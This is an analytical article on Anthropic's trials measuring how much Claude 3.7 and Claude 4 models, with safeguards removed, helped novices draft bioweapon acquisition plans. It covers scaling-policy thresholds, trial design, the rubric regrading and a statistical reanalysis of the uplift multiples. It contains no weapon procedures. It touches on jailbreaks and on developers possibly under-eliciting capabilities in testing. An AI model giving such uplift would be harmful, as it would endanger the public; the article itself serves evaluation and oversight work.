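# Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition-planning trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4

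## What the trials were meant to decide

In 2025 Anthropic published the results of controlled trials measuring how much its Claude models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Each participant drafted an acquisition plan covering the whole route to a weapon. The control group used only internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans on an unpublished rubric. In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported that the average score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 2.1 times the average without it. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models reported ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. In both rounds every plan contained at least one critical failure, an error that would by itself stop the plan from working.

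These figures measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with access to an AI model than with only the tools otherwise available. The uplift multiple is the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the group without it, so averages of 50 and 20 percent give a multiple of 2.5. The multiple can be high because the group without the model scored poorly, as well as because the model is strong.

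Anthropic ran the trials to help it choose between two sets of protections before releasing each model. The choice depended on whether the model could give serious help to a would-be attacker with only a basic scientific education.

### The policy and its threshold

The rules for that choice are in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic judges its own compliance. The policy sets levels of ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards that a model needs at each level.

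Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate STEM degree) create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold, for models that could help moderately resourced states' weapons programs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May, lists the two as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. The lower threshold's wording did not change, so CBRN-3 can refer to it in both rounds of trials.

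An appendix to the policy defines the threshold more exactly. Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as each new generation of models comes into ordinary use. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and in the trials the control group had to use a later internet than that of 2023. Anything useful that had since become easier to find online would have raised the control group's scores and made the multiple lower than it would have been against a true 2023 baseline.

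The definition is still loose in places. It does not quantify "significantly", and Anthropic writes that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would prompt stronger measures. The summary in the body of the policy also refers to making or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, while the appendix says "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Taken literally, the appendix sets the lower bar because help with obtaining a weapon would be enough, which fits trials built around acquisition.

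A model that reaches CBRN-3 needs the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) instead of the baseline, ASL-2. Each level has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief could use to run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, enforces a usage policy, uses automated tools to detect misuse and defends the weights against opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, it must show that its safeguards hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, which requires several layers of defense, testing by people who try to break the safeguards, monitoring and quick repair of flaws. It must also give the weights strong protection against most attackers, including organized criminals and terrorist groups, though the standard doesn't require protection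 against state programs that specifically target the company.

Strictly speaking, the ASL labels have referred only to protections since the 2024 version of the policy. The system cards still use phrases such as "ASL-3 capabilities" to mean capabilities at the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the trials were run under the earlier version.

### Ruling out and ruling in

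Under the RSP, Anthropic can treat a model as safe enough for ASL-2 only if, after comprehensive testing, it can make an affirmative case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote to the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic notes that for a substantial period, models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold while the company still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

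Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses a performance target, the evaluators conclude that it lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. This has a higher bar, since the model must perform consistently and reliably on tasks that would indicate a dangerous capability.

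Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations, which try to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic describes rule-in evaluations, which try to show that a model is above the threshold, as much harder and more complex because they typically involve human uplift trials. A rule-in result also would not change the immediate decision, since a company that cannot show its model is below the threshold must upgrade its protections anyway. Anthropic set out to rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and CBRN-4 for both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

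Although Anthropic associates human uplift trials with ruling in, it used the plan-writing trials, which are of this kind, mainly for ruling out. For Opus 4, Anthropic judged the result too close to the bar to settle the matter. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a May 2025 TIME article, Perrigo quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on what this meant: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

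Testers can rule out a capability only if they have tried hard to bring it out, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever it knows. Under the RSP, Anthropic must also assume that attackers may steal the weights or find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its refusals), so it must test models without the safety mechanisms that could hide what they can do. Evaluators therefore use a helpful-only model, a version with its refusal training and other safeguards removed. The trials concern what Claude could contribute if its protections failed, which is more than a member of the public would get by putting the same questions to the released product.

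### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

The threat model (who might do harm and how) centers on a determined person or group with some technical education and no experience with weapons. Kaplan's example to Perrigo was "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The worry is that a model might enable such a person to make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, especially those with the largest consequences, such as weapons that could cause pandemics. Kaplan said that the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses, not every one that might kill people.

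Anthropic describes the route to a bioweapon as demanding in both knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often containing one or more bottlenecks. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic deliberately omits the details of its threat models because publishing them might make attempts more likely. It consulted experts from Deloitte, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and elsewhere, who stressed that most of the danger from AI models comes from help with long processes that need repeated interactions, and much less from single facts that anyone can look up.

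The length of the process matters because small gains at each step compound. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps and a novice has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Advice that lifts every step to 90 percent more than triples that chance, to about 35 percent. But if the novice has no chance of completing one of the steps, the overall chance is zero, however good the advice on the other nine. This is only a sketch, since real steps are not independent and people can try again. It broadly resembles Anthropic's approach, which is to study several bottlenecks and estimate success rates over the whole process for people with and without the model.

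### Why score a whole plan

Many of Anthropic's biological evaluations are component tests, each covering one piece of knowledge or skill. They include questions on virology with images, laboratory protocols, and particular stages of weapon development. These tests are easy to repeat on every new version of a model, but high scores on them don't necessarily show that the model can carry out a whole task.

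Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human expert baseline on the virology questions. It did better than domain experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. On a longer task, in which it worked through 13 subtasks by itself with software tools, it scored 69.7 percent, between the 50 percent line for ruling the capability out and the 80 percent line for ruling it in. No participant who used the model wrote a plan free of critical failures, although the virology result alone would have suggested that it was a dangerous adviser. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a post about the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, concluded that the company's models could not reliably guide a novice through key practical steps.

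Answering test questions differs from helping a novice in large part because the questions are already framed. A novice with a project has to work out which questions to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and make the answers fit together. The model may help with all of this, or the novice may misuse good advice, and only a test with human participants can detect either. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly argues that performance on a quiz is not enough. It says evaluations should involve real people, resemble the feared scenario, and compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

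The most direct test would be to see whether people using Claude could carry out their plans, but no one can run that test. Researchers can watch novices attempt harmless laboratory procedures, but this covers only the manual parts of the process. A written plan is the closest a developer can safely get to testing the whole process. To write one, a participant must choose an approach, put the steps in order and make sure that each step supplies what the next one needs. A grader can then find where the plan would fail.

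A written plan does not show whether its writer could carry it out. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios, which also depend on access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skills that are hard to put into words, such as laboratory technique. Plans are therefore better evidence for ruling a capability out than for ruling it in, since people who cannot produce a workable plan on paper are unlikely to do better in a laboratory, where they would face further obstacles. Even ruling a capability out is uncertain, because participants had at most two days, while the attacker in the policy has up to a year and could correct some of the errors left after two days.

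Few developers had evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven AI companies, and its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic with such a trial. The other six were DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

### From Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

The first results came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Hvylya, a news site relaying a TIME investigation, members of the red team were at a conference in California when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that the coming model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Anthropic delayed the release for ten days while the team reviewed the data. It then released the model under ASL-2, judging it sufficiently far from the threshold, and warned of "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.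 After the launch, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

The second round covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of the policy took effect. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, making Opus 4 the first Claude model under ASL-3. Anthropic described using ASL-3 as a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4's capabilities required it.

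## How the trials were run and how the plans were graded

The two rounds of trials followed the same basic procedure but differed in who took part, what came with the model and how much Anthropic published about the design.

| | Claude 3.7 round | Claude 4 round |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in several snapshots | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Participants | Anthropic employees in one trial, outside participants from Sepal in the other | Outside participants from SepalAI and Mercor |
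| Group size | Unpublished | 8 to 10 |
| Time | 12 hours across two days | Up to two days |
| Control group | Basic internet resources | Basic internet resources |
| Group with the model | The same, plus Claude without safeguards | The same, plus Claude without safeguards |
| Features of the model | Extended thinking | Extended thinking and the Research tool |
| Coaching in using tools | None | None |
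| Graders | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Deloitte, with an updated rubric |

### The participants and the task

SepalAI (called Sepal in the February system card) and Mercor supply AI developers with contract workers. The participants represented the inexperienced attacker described in the RSP. Anthropic calls them novices in both system cards but does not give their qualifications.

Employees are easy to recruit and easier for a company to trust with a model that has no safeguards, but they differ from most people who might misuse it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that coworkers may help each other when the study aims to measure individual performance. Anthropic's second Claude 3.7 trial used outsiders,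 which provided a check on both problems, and the Claude 4 round used only outsiders.

Each participant appears to have written a separate plan, since Anthropic reports average scores across participants and the critical failures that participants encountered. However, its statement that groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan could also describe teamwork. If the control group and the two groups with Claude were all that size, the Claude 4 round involved 24 to 30 people.

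Anthropic has not published the instructions to participants, and its short descriptions of the task differ slightly. In the February card, it asks whether models help people plan how to "acquire" a biological weapon. In the May card, it uses "synthesize" instead. "Acquire" is broader, since a person can acquire something without making it. Both cards otherwise refer to an acquisition plan, so the difference may be only in wording.

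There is often more than one way to do a biological task. Participants asked for a whole plan on paper can choose any of them, while a laboratory study can usually equip its participants for only one or a few. The people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed, who had run uplift studies, knew of this advantage, but many were very doubtful that a paper exercise is a good substitute for the real process.

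### What the participants could use

Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no guidance on how to use it. In the Claude 4 round, those with access to the model used it through Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application. They could turn on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the Research tool, which runs a series of web searches and writes up the findings. Anthropic does not mention the Research tool in describing the earlier round. The Claude 4 scores therefore measure the model and its search tool together, and the tool may account for some of the difference between the rounds.

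Practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that results depend heavily on participants' skill with AI, and that participants often use the model less than researchers expect, while others rely on it so much that they forget they can also search the internet. Most of the practitioners thought that a trial meant to find the most a model can contribute should recruit people who already know how to use AI tools, or train participants first. Training only the group with the model might also teach its members some biology and inflate the difference between the groups, but training both groups avoids much of this.

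Anthropic did not coach the participants. This is realistic for a newcomer's first two days with a model, but less so for the attacker in the RSP, who has up to a year and could learn to ask better questions. The trials could therefore understate how much Claude would help such an attacker. The size of any understatement depends on how familiar the participants already were with AI, which Anthropic does not report. The Anthropic employees presumably knew Claude well, but the contractors may not have.

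Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude, which are copies saved at different stages of training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lists six: an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. It used several snapshots in the uplift trials but does not identify them or give separate scores. It did not repeat the trials on the final model, but checked that the final model's results on the automated tests fell within the range of the earlier snapshots' results. This is reasonable evidence that the model had not changed dramatically. However, many of the automated tests are component tests, which could miss what the trials were meant to measure.

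In the Claude 4 round, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic considers "likely less capable" than the final model, so the group's score is probably somewhat lower than it would have been with the final model. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change its decision.

A helpful-only model, meaning one without safeguards, can give worse advice than the released model, and a trial that uses it would then understate the risk. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the final Claude 4 models, with their safety training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions, possibly because the helpful-only versions came from an earlier stage of training.

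### How Deloitte scored the plans

Deloitte's graders gave each plan a percentage score using a detailed rubric that covered key steps of the acquisition pathway. Anthropic describes the graders as biodefense experts but does not say how many there were. Deloitte updated the rubric between the rounds and applied the new version to the Claude 3.7 trial as well.

In its fullest explanation of the score, a single sentence, Anthropic says it grades whole tasks, whether done by a person or an AI agent, by how close the output was, "biomolecularly speaking", to a working solution. This indicates that the score is meant to reflect technical correctness, as judged by a specialist, more than how complete or persuasive a plan looks. It is unclear from this sentence how much credit went to other parts of the pathway. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the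 risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, suggest that the trial may have partly covered how a person would gain access to laboratories and equipment, but they could not be certain from the published description.

The percentage is not a probability of success. If a plan had ten steps of equal value, with nine right and a mistake in the tenth that would stop everything, a grader who simply counted correct steps would give it 90 percent, although the plan would fail. The graders' separate record of critical failures is therefore as important as the score. Anthropic reported these failures only in words in the February card, but charted them beside the scores in the May card. It does not explain whether a critical failure also lowered a plan's score, or by how much.

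Anthropic also examined whether attempts at whole tasks failed because of problems with the model's long-term reasoning, gaps in its biological knowledge or difficulty interacting with its environment. This analysis could show whether a better model would soon avoid the errors, because gaps in knowledge are probably easier to fix than trouble keeping a long plan coherent. Anthropic does not report what it found for the plans in the trials.

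### What the reports leave out

Readers can use the STREAM standard to judge how well Anthropic described the trials. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the threat a test concerns, how the graders worked, which model the testers used and how they interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it meets every criterion.

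This first version formally covers only benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. An appendix gives preliminary advice on human uplift studies. Both appeared after the two system cards, so Anthropic could not have followed them. But the standard's criteria for human graders and human comparison groups apply naturally to these trials, and the standard mentions the Claude 4 trial in a footnote. It says that such tests can provide valuable information, but that their value may be limited "if third parties cannot scrutinize the methodology used".

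By this standard, the system cards do well on some points. Anthropic states what kind of attacker it has in mind, what results would worry it, where it found the outside participants, how long they had, and what resources each group could use. It also gives average scores with a margin. Most of the gaps are in the experimental design and the grading.

Anthropic used the trials mainly to rule out danger, so the direction of any error matters. An overestimate of the uplift multiple might lead the company to add unnecessary protections, while an underestimate might lead it to release a dangerous model with weaker protections.

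Anthropic calls the trials "controlled" but does not say how it decided who got Claude. If participants chose for themselves, or if Anthropic filled one group first, the groups might have differed in ability or motivation from the start, which could have made Claude's effect look larger or smaller than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such studies, stresses that without sound randomization, a difference between groups does not show that the AI caused it. It also notes that Anthropic uses the word "uplift" without a methodological definition. Unlike Anthropic, the American research organization RAND (2024) stated that it had randomly chosen which teams got a language model in its own attack-planning study.

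Random assignment can produce unbalanced groups by chance, especially when the groups are small. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 20 participants, five of whom have useful laboratory training, into two groups of ten. The chance that at least four of the five end up in the same group is about 30 percent. A table of participants' backgrounds by group would let readers check for such an imbalance.

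**Participants' backgrounds.** Such a table would also show whether the participants resembled the attacker Anthropic had in mind. "Novice" might describe someone with a biology degree but no experience with weapons, or someone with no scientific training. The biology graduate would probably write a better plan using only the internet, leaving less room for Claude to multiply the score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of a novice and describe participants' education, experience in chemistry and biology, and familiarity with AI.

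Without the group sizes for Claude 3.7, readers cannot judge how much the average depended on a few people. One exceptional plan shifts the average four times as much in a group of five as in a group of twenty. The omission matters more because Anthropic tested several snapshots. If each had only a few users, the combined average could hide large differences between snapshots.

The control group had access to "basic internet resources", which Anthropic does not define. By 2025, search engines were building AI into their results and some online material was written by AI, so control participants could have had help from a model without looking for it. They could also have used a commercial chatbot in the evening between the two days of work. Either would have raised the control group's scores and made Claude appear less helpful than it was. McCaslin and colleagues suggest restricting certain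 websites or giving participants monitored devices, and reporting any breaches. Anthropic may have taken such steps, but it doesn't describe any.

Anthropic does not say how it paid the participants, whether it rewarded good plans or how much of the available time they used. Participants with only a search engine and no bonus might stop early, which would lower the control score and inflate the multiple. A real attacker would presumably be far more persistent. STREAM therefore asks developers to report how they motivated comparison groups and how much time those groups had.

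Anthropic does not say whether Deloitte's graders were blind to which plans came from people with access to the model. Graders who knew, and who expected Claude to help, might have scored those plans more generously, raising the multiple. Removing the labels may not be enough, because a plan written with a chatbot often has a recognizable style. Even a blind grader may give too much credit to fluent, well-organized text, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists as a threat to this kind of study. A rubric tied to specific technical points should reduce the problem, but outsiders cannot check how specific this one was.

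**Agreement between graders.** If one specialist gave a plan 40 percent and another gave it 65, the gap would be as large as many of the differences the trial was trying to detect. Random disagreement of this sort makes the averages less precise. It would be more serious if a strict grader marked most of one group's plans and a lenient grader marked most of the other's. Researchers usually deal with this by having at least two people score each plan and publishing how often they agreed. Anthropic describes a different test, its 33 questions on biological weapons, as having "low scoring reliability due to human grading", which is some reason for concern here. Specialists graded those answers by hand with a rubric for each question, and a long plan gives graders more room to differ than a single answer does.

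For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the weaker protections, the gaps that matter most are those that might have hidden some uplift. The control group may have had AI help, participants may have been unskilled with the model, and the snapshots tested may have been weaker than the final version. A somewhat inflated multiple would have made little difference to Anthropic's decision to adopt the stricter protections for Opus 4, but it would matter to anyone citing 2.53 as a measure of how much the model helps.

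### How much secrecy the subject requires

Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because it considers them sensitive. The case for withholding is strongest for the rubric, because a list of the points that specialists look for in a workable plan is close to an answer key, and an attacker could use a list of critical failures to learn which mistakes to avoid. Even scores for the separate steps could reveal where a model is most useful. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the outside organizations that test its models.

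Ho and Berg accept part of this argument. They acknowledge that developers face difficult tradeoffs, and that the right amount of disclosure depends on whether an evaluation is meant for the public, other scientists, policymakers or the company itself. But they doubt that avoiding dangerous information is the whole explanation, since developers often leave out details that seem both harmless and important. For example, they point out that Anthropic does not say whether a plan in the Claude 4 trial could score more than 100 percent. The answer would not help an attacker, but readers need it to interpret Anthropic's thresholds.

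The same is true of most of the gaps above. Saying that two specialists independently scored every plan without knowing which group it came from would reveal no biology. Anthropic published the group sizes for Claude 4, so it evidently did not consider them hazardous. They may be missing for Claude 3.7 for more ordinary reasons. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers usually write these reports on tight commercial schedules.

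McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave genuinely dangerous details out of the public report but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The public would then know that someone without a stake in the release had examined the rubric and the grading. Anthropic's arrangement with its testing partners partly follows this proposal, but the company's descriptions of the trials include no such statement, and Deloitte, which helped test the models, also graded the plans.

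Independent confirmation matters because of Anthropic's incentives. Ho and Berg point out that a developer could benefit from testing or reporting too little, since a worrying result brings extra safety requirements. They conclude that outsiders can do little more than trust developers, even those that disclose the most. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all get less out of their models in testing than the models can do, and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much less. Neither critique shows that Anthropic's results are wrong, and Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because the published evidence could not rule out the danger.

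### How Anthropic's reporting compared with that of other companies

Other developers disclosed less. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, out of seven companies compared. The institute gathered its evidence between 24 March and 24 June, and Anthropic released the Claude 4 models during that period.

The finding describes only the companies' testing at that time. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI had already run an uplift trial with GPT-4, and they also mention one for Meta's Llama 3. Anthropic differed from the other companies in reporting such a trial for its current models.

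Anthropic's other biological testing was also more extensive. Ho and Berg counted ten kinds of biological risk evaluation for Claude Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that Anthropic gave more detail on each. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological risks but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

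Even so, the institute's reviewers were dissatisfied with the leading companies. One wrote that the reasoning linking a given test to the risk, with its limitations, "is usually absent". The institute advised Anthropic to include that reasoning in its system cards.

Anthropic did not include a human uplift trial in its risk assessment for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) listed this among the areas where the company had got worse, though it again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade.

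## The scores and the uplift multiples

In every comparison Anthropic published, participants with Claude scored higher on average than participants with only the internet. The table gives the averages from the two system cards, the difference and ratio calculated from those rounded averages, and the multiples Anthropic reported.

| Trial | Without Claude | With Claude | Difference | Ratio | Reported multiple |
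|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | 2.08 | about 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | 2.11 | about 2.1× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.52 | 2.53× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.68 | 1.70× |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gives a single multiple for both trials and calls it "within-group" uplift, apparently because it compared contractors with contractors and employees with employees. Comparing employees who used Claude with contractors who did not would have given a multiple of 2.4, but part of that would have come from differences between the two groups. Employees scored 3 points higher than contractors when neither used Claude, and 7 points higher when both did.

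The two trials had different participants but gave almost the same multiple, which is some reassurance that the result did not depend on who took part. Some of the agreement was probably luck, however. If the "±" figures show how widely individual scores varied, and each group had about nine members, two trials of the same model would typically give multiples about 20 percent apart.

Scores varied much more among people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than among those without it, and one employee with the model reached 91 percent. Uneven skill with Claude, or differences between the snapshots, could explain the wider spread. Anthropic says in a chart caption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed comparably to an earlier model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The February trials therefore did not show a clear rise between the two models.

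The Claude 4 multiples differ slightly from the ratios in the table, but rounding can explain the difference. A control average of 24.8 percent, which rounds to 25, would fit both multiples Anthropic published.

### The second grading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the Claude 3.7 trial, the uplift multiple (the Claude group's score divided by the control group's) fell from about 2.1× to 1.53×, even though the model and the participants were the same.

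With both trials scored on the updated rubric, the multiple rose from 1.53× for Claude 3.7 to 2.53× for Claude 4, an increase of 65 percent. The multiples in the two system cards, 2.1× and 2.53×, differ by only about 20 percent because the first was scored on the older rubric. The same-rubric comparison is still imperfect, because different people took part in the second round and those with Claude also had its Research tool.

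The regrading matters even more for Claude Sonnet 4. Its 1.70× is a small improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regraded 1.53×, but looks like a step backward from the original 2.1×. The improvement fits Anthropic's other biological tests, in which Sonnet 4 generally did somewhat better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worse than Opus 4.

The choice of rubric can change the uplift multiple. Suppose a plan needs ten steps. A participant without the model names four of them and describes two correctly, while a participant with the model names eight and describes three correctly. If the rubric gives a point for each step named, the scores are 40 and 80 percent and the multiple is 2. If it gives points only for correct descriptions, the scores are 20 and 30 percent and the multiple is 1.5. Both rubrics are reasonable, but they measure different things. McCaslin and colleagues warn that different scoring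 methods can produce radically different scores, which also lets evaluators choose the method with the more favorable result.

There is no sign that Anthropic chose the new rubric for that reason. The change made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look less helpful, but Anthropic had already released that model. The new rubric may also have lowered the Claude 4 multiples, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic has not published Claude 4 results scored with the old one.

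In its text, Anthropic gives the regraded result only as a multiple, and very different changes in the scores could have lowered it to 1.53×. The contractors' original averages were 24 percent for the control group and 50 percent with Claude. If the new rubric had added 25 points to every plan, the averages would have become 49 and 75 percent, and the multiple would have fallen to 1.53 while the gap stayed at 26 points. If the control average had instead stayed at 24 percent and the average with Claude had fallen to about 37 percent, the multiple would have been the same, but the gap would have halved.

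The second explanation seems more likely. The Claude 4 control group, which Deloitte graded on the updated rubric, averaged 25 percent, close to the 24 and 27 percent that the earlier control groups averaged on the old rubric. If the regraded Claude 3.7 control group also scored about 25 percent, the group with the model scored about 38 percent. The updated rubric would then have given less credit for what Claude 3.7 Sonnet added to the plans. This inference depends on the control groups in the two rounds being similar, and Anthropic published too little about the participants to check.

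The change of rubric also affects how a model's multiple compares with a fixed limit. In both rounds Anthropic treated 2.8× as the highest multiple that kept risk acceptable. If the old rubric had raised the Opus 4 multiple in the same proportion as it raised the Claude 3.7 multiple, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5×. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for a different model, so 3.5× is not a good estimate of its score under the old rubric. But an effect of that size would have been enough to move Opus 4 from below the limit to above it.

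### How precise the multiples are

Anthropic does not define "±" in its description of the Claude 4 trial. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. It could be the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new participants. Or it could be the margin of a 95 percent confidence interval, which is about twice the standard error. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the measure and, for a confidence interval, to give the confidence level.

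The choice makes a large difference to how much weight the multiples can bear. Anthropic gives no interval for the multiples themselves, so the intervals below are an independent calculation from its published averages and are not Anthropic's results. They assume nine people in each group, the middle of the published range of 8 to 10. If "±" is the standard deviation, the calculation for Opus 4 goes as follows:

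1. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For both the control group and the Opus 4 group, this is 13 / √9, or 4.33 points.
2. As a share of the average, the error is 4.33 / 25, or 17.3 percent, for the control group. For the Opus 4 group it is 4.33 / 63, or 6.9 percent.
3. The relative error of the ratio combines the two: √(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186.
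4. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and 1.96 × 0.186 = 0.365. For a ratio it is best to work on a logarithmic scale, which turns this into a factor of e^0.365, or 1.44.
5. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by 1.44 gives an interval of roughly 1.75 to 3.6.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4, with an average of 42 and a standard deviation of 11, gives a factor of 1.46 and an interval of roughly 1.15 to 2.5. The other two readings of "±" make both intervals wider.

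| If "±" is the | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.75 to 3.6 | 1.15 to 2.5 |
| Margin of a 95 percent interval | 1.45 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.85 to 7.6 | 0.55 to 5.3 |

The last row is very unlikely to be right. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine would mean a standard deviation of 39 points. For the control group to have that much variation with an average of only 25 percent, the scores would have to be close to all or nothing, such as two plans near 95 percent and seven near 5 percent. Novices with only a search engine probably did not produce scores like that. (This assumes that scores run from 0 to 100.)

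Choosing between the first two rows is harder. A standard deviation of 13 points would be ordinary for these scores, and so would the 17 to 20 points that the second row implies. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic uses "±" for the precision of an average. For example, it reports that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% ± 0.30% of a set of harmful requests. Each response either counts as harmless or doesn't, so the standard deviation of individual responses would be about 12 points, far more than 0.30. If the symbol has the same meaning in the uplift trial, the second row is the better guide. But different teams may have written the two parts of the card and followed different conventions.

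On either reading, people with Opus 4 clearly wrote higher-scoring plans than people without it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and both Opus 4 intervals extend well above 2.8×. For Sonnet 4, the first reading suggests a real but possibly small benefit, while the second is also consistent with no benefit. In a September 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that participants with the Claude 4 models "received much higher scores", especially those with Opus 4. For Opus 4, the results support that description better than a multiple with two decimal places.

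Even the narrower intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty. With groups this small, statisticians normally replace 1.96 with a larger number, here about 2.2, which widens the first Opus 4 interval to about 1.7 to 3.8. The intervals also account only for chance differences in who ended up in each group, not for disagreement among graders or the choice of rubric. The regrading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that the rubric alone could matter as much as the difference between two models.

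Small groups can also miss a real effect. With nine people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, a trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 17 or 18 points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If a model really raised scores from 25 to 35 percent, a multiple of 1.4, a trial of this size would miss it about two times out of three. This matters for a test meant to rule out danger, because finding no clear uplift might only mean that the trial was too small. McCaslin and colleagues accept that cost often keeps these studies small, but ask researchers to say what their study is large enough to show.

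Without the group sizes, similar intervals for the Claude 3.7 trials can only be guessed. The reported spread with the model, ±20 or ±21, was larger than in the Claude 4 groups. If the groups had nine people each and "±" is read the same way, those averages would have been less precise.

### Ratios and differences

Most of the uncertainty in the Opus 4 multiple comes from the control group, which accounts for about 86 percent of the combined variance (the square of the error) in step 3 above. Both groups have the same "±" figure, but that error is a much larger share of the control group's score of 25 than of the Opus 4 group's 63.

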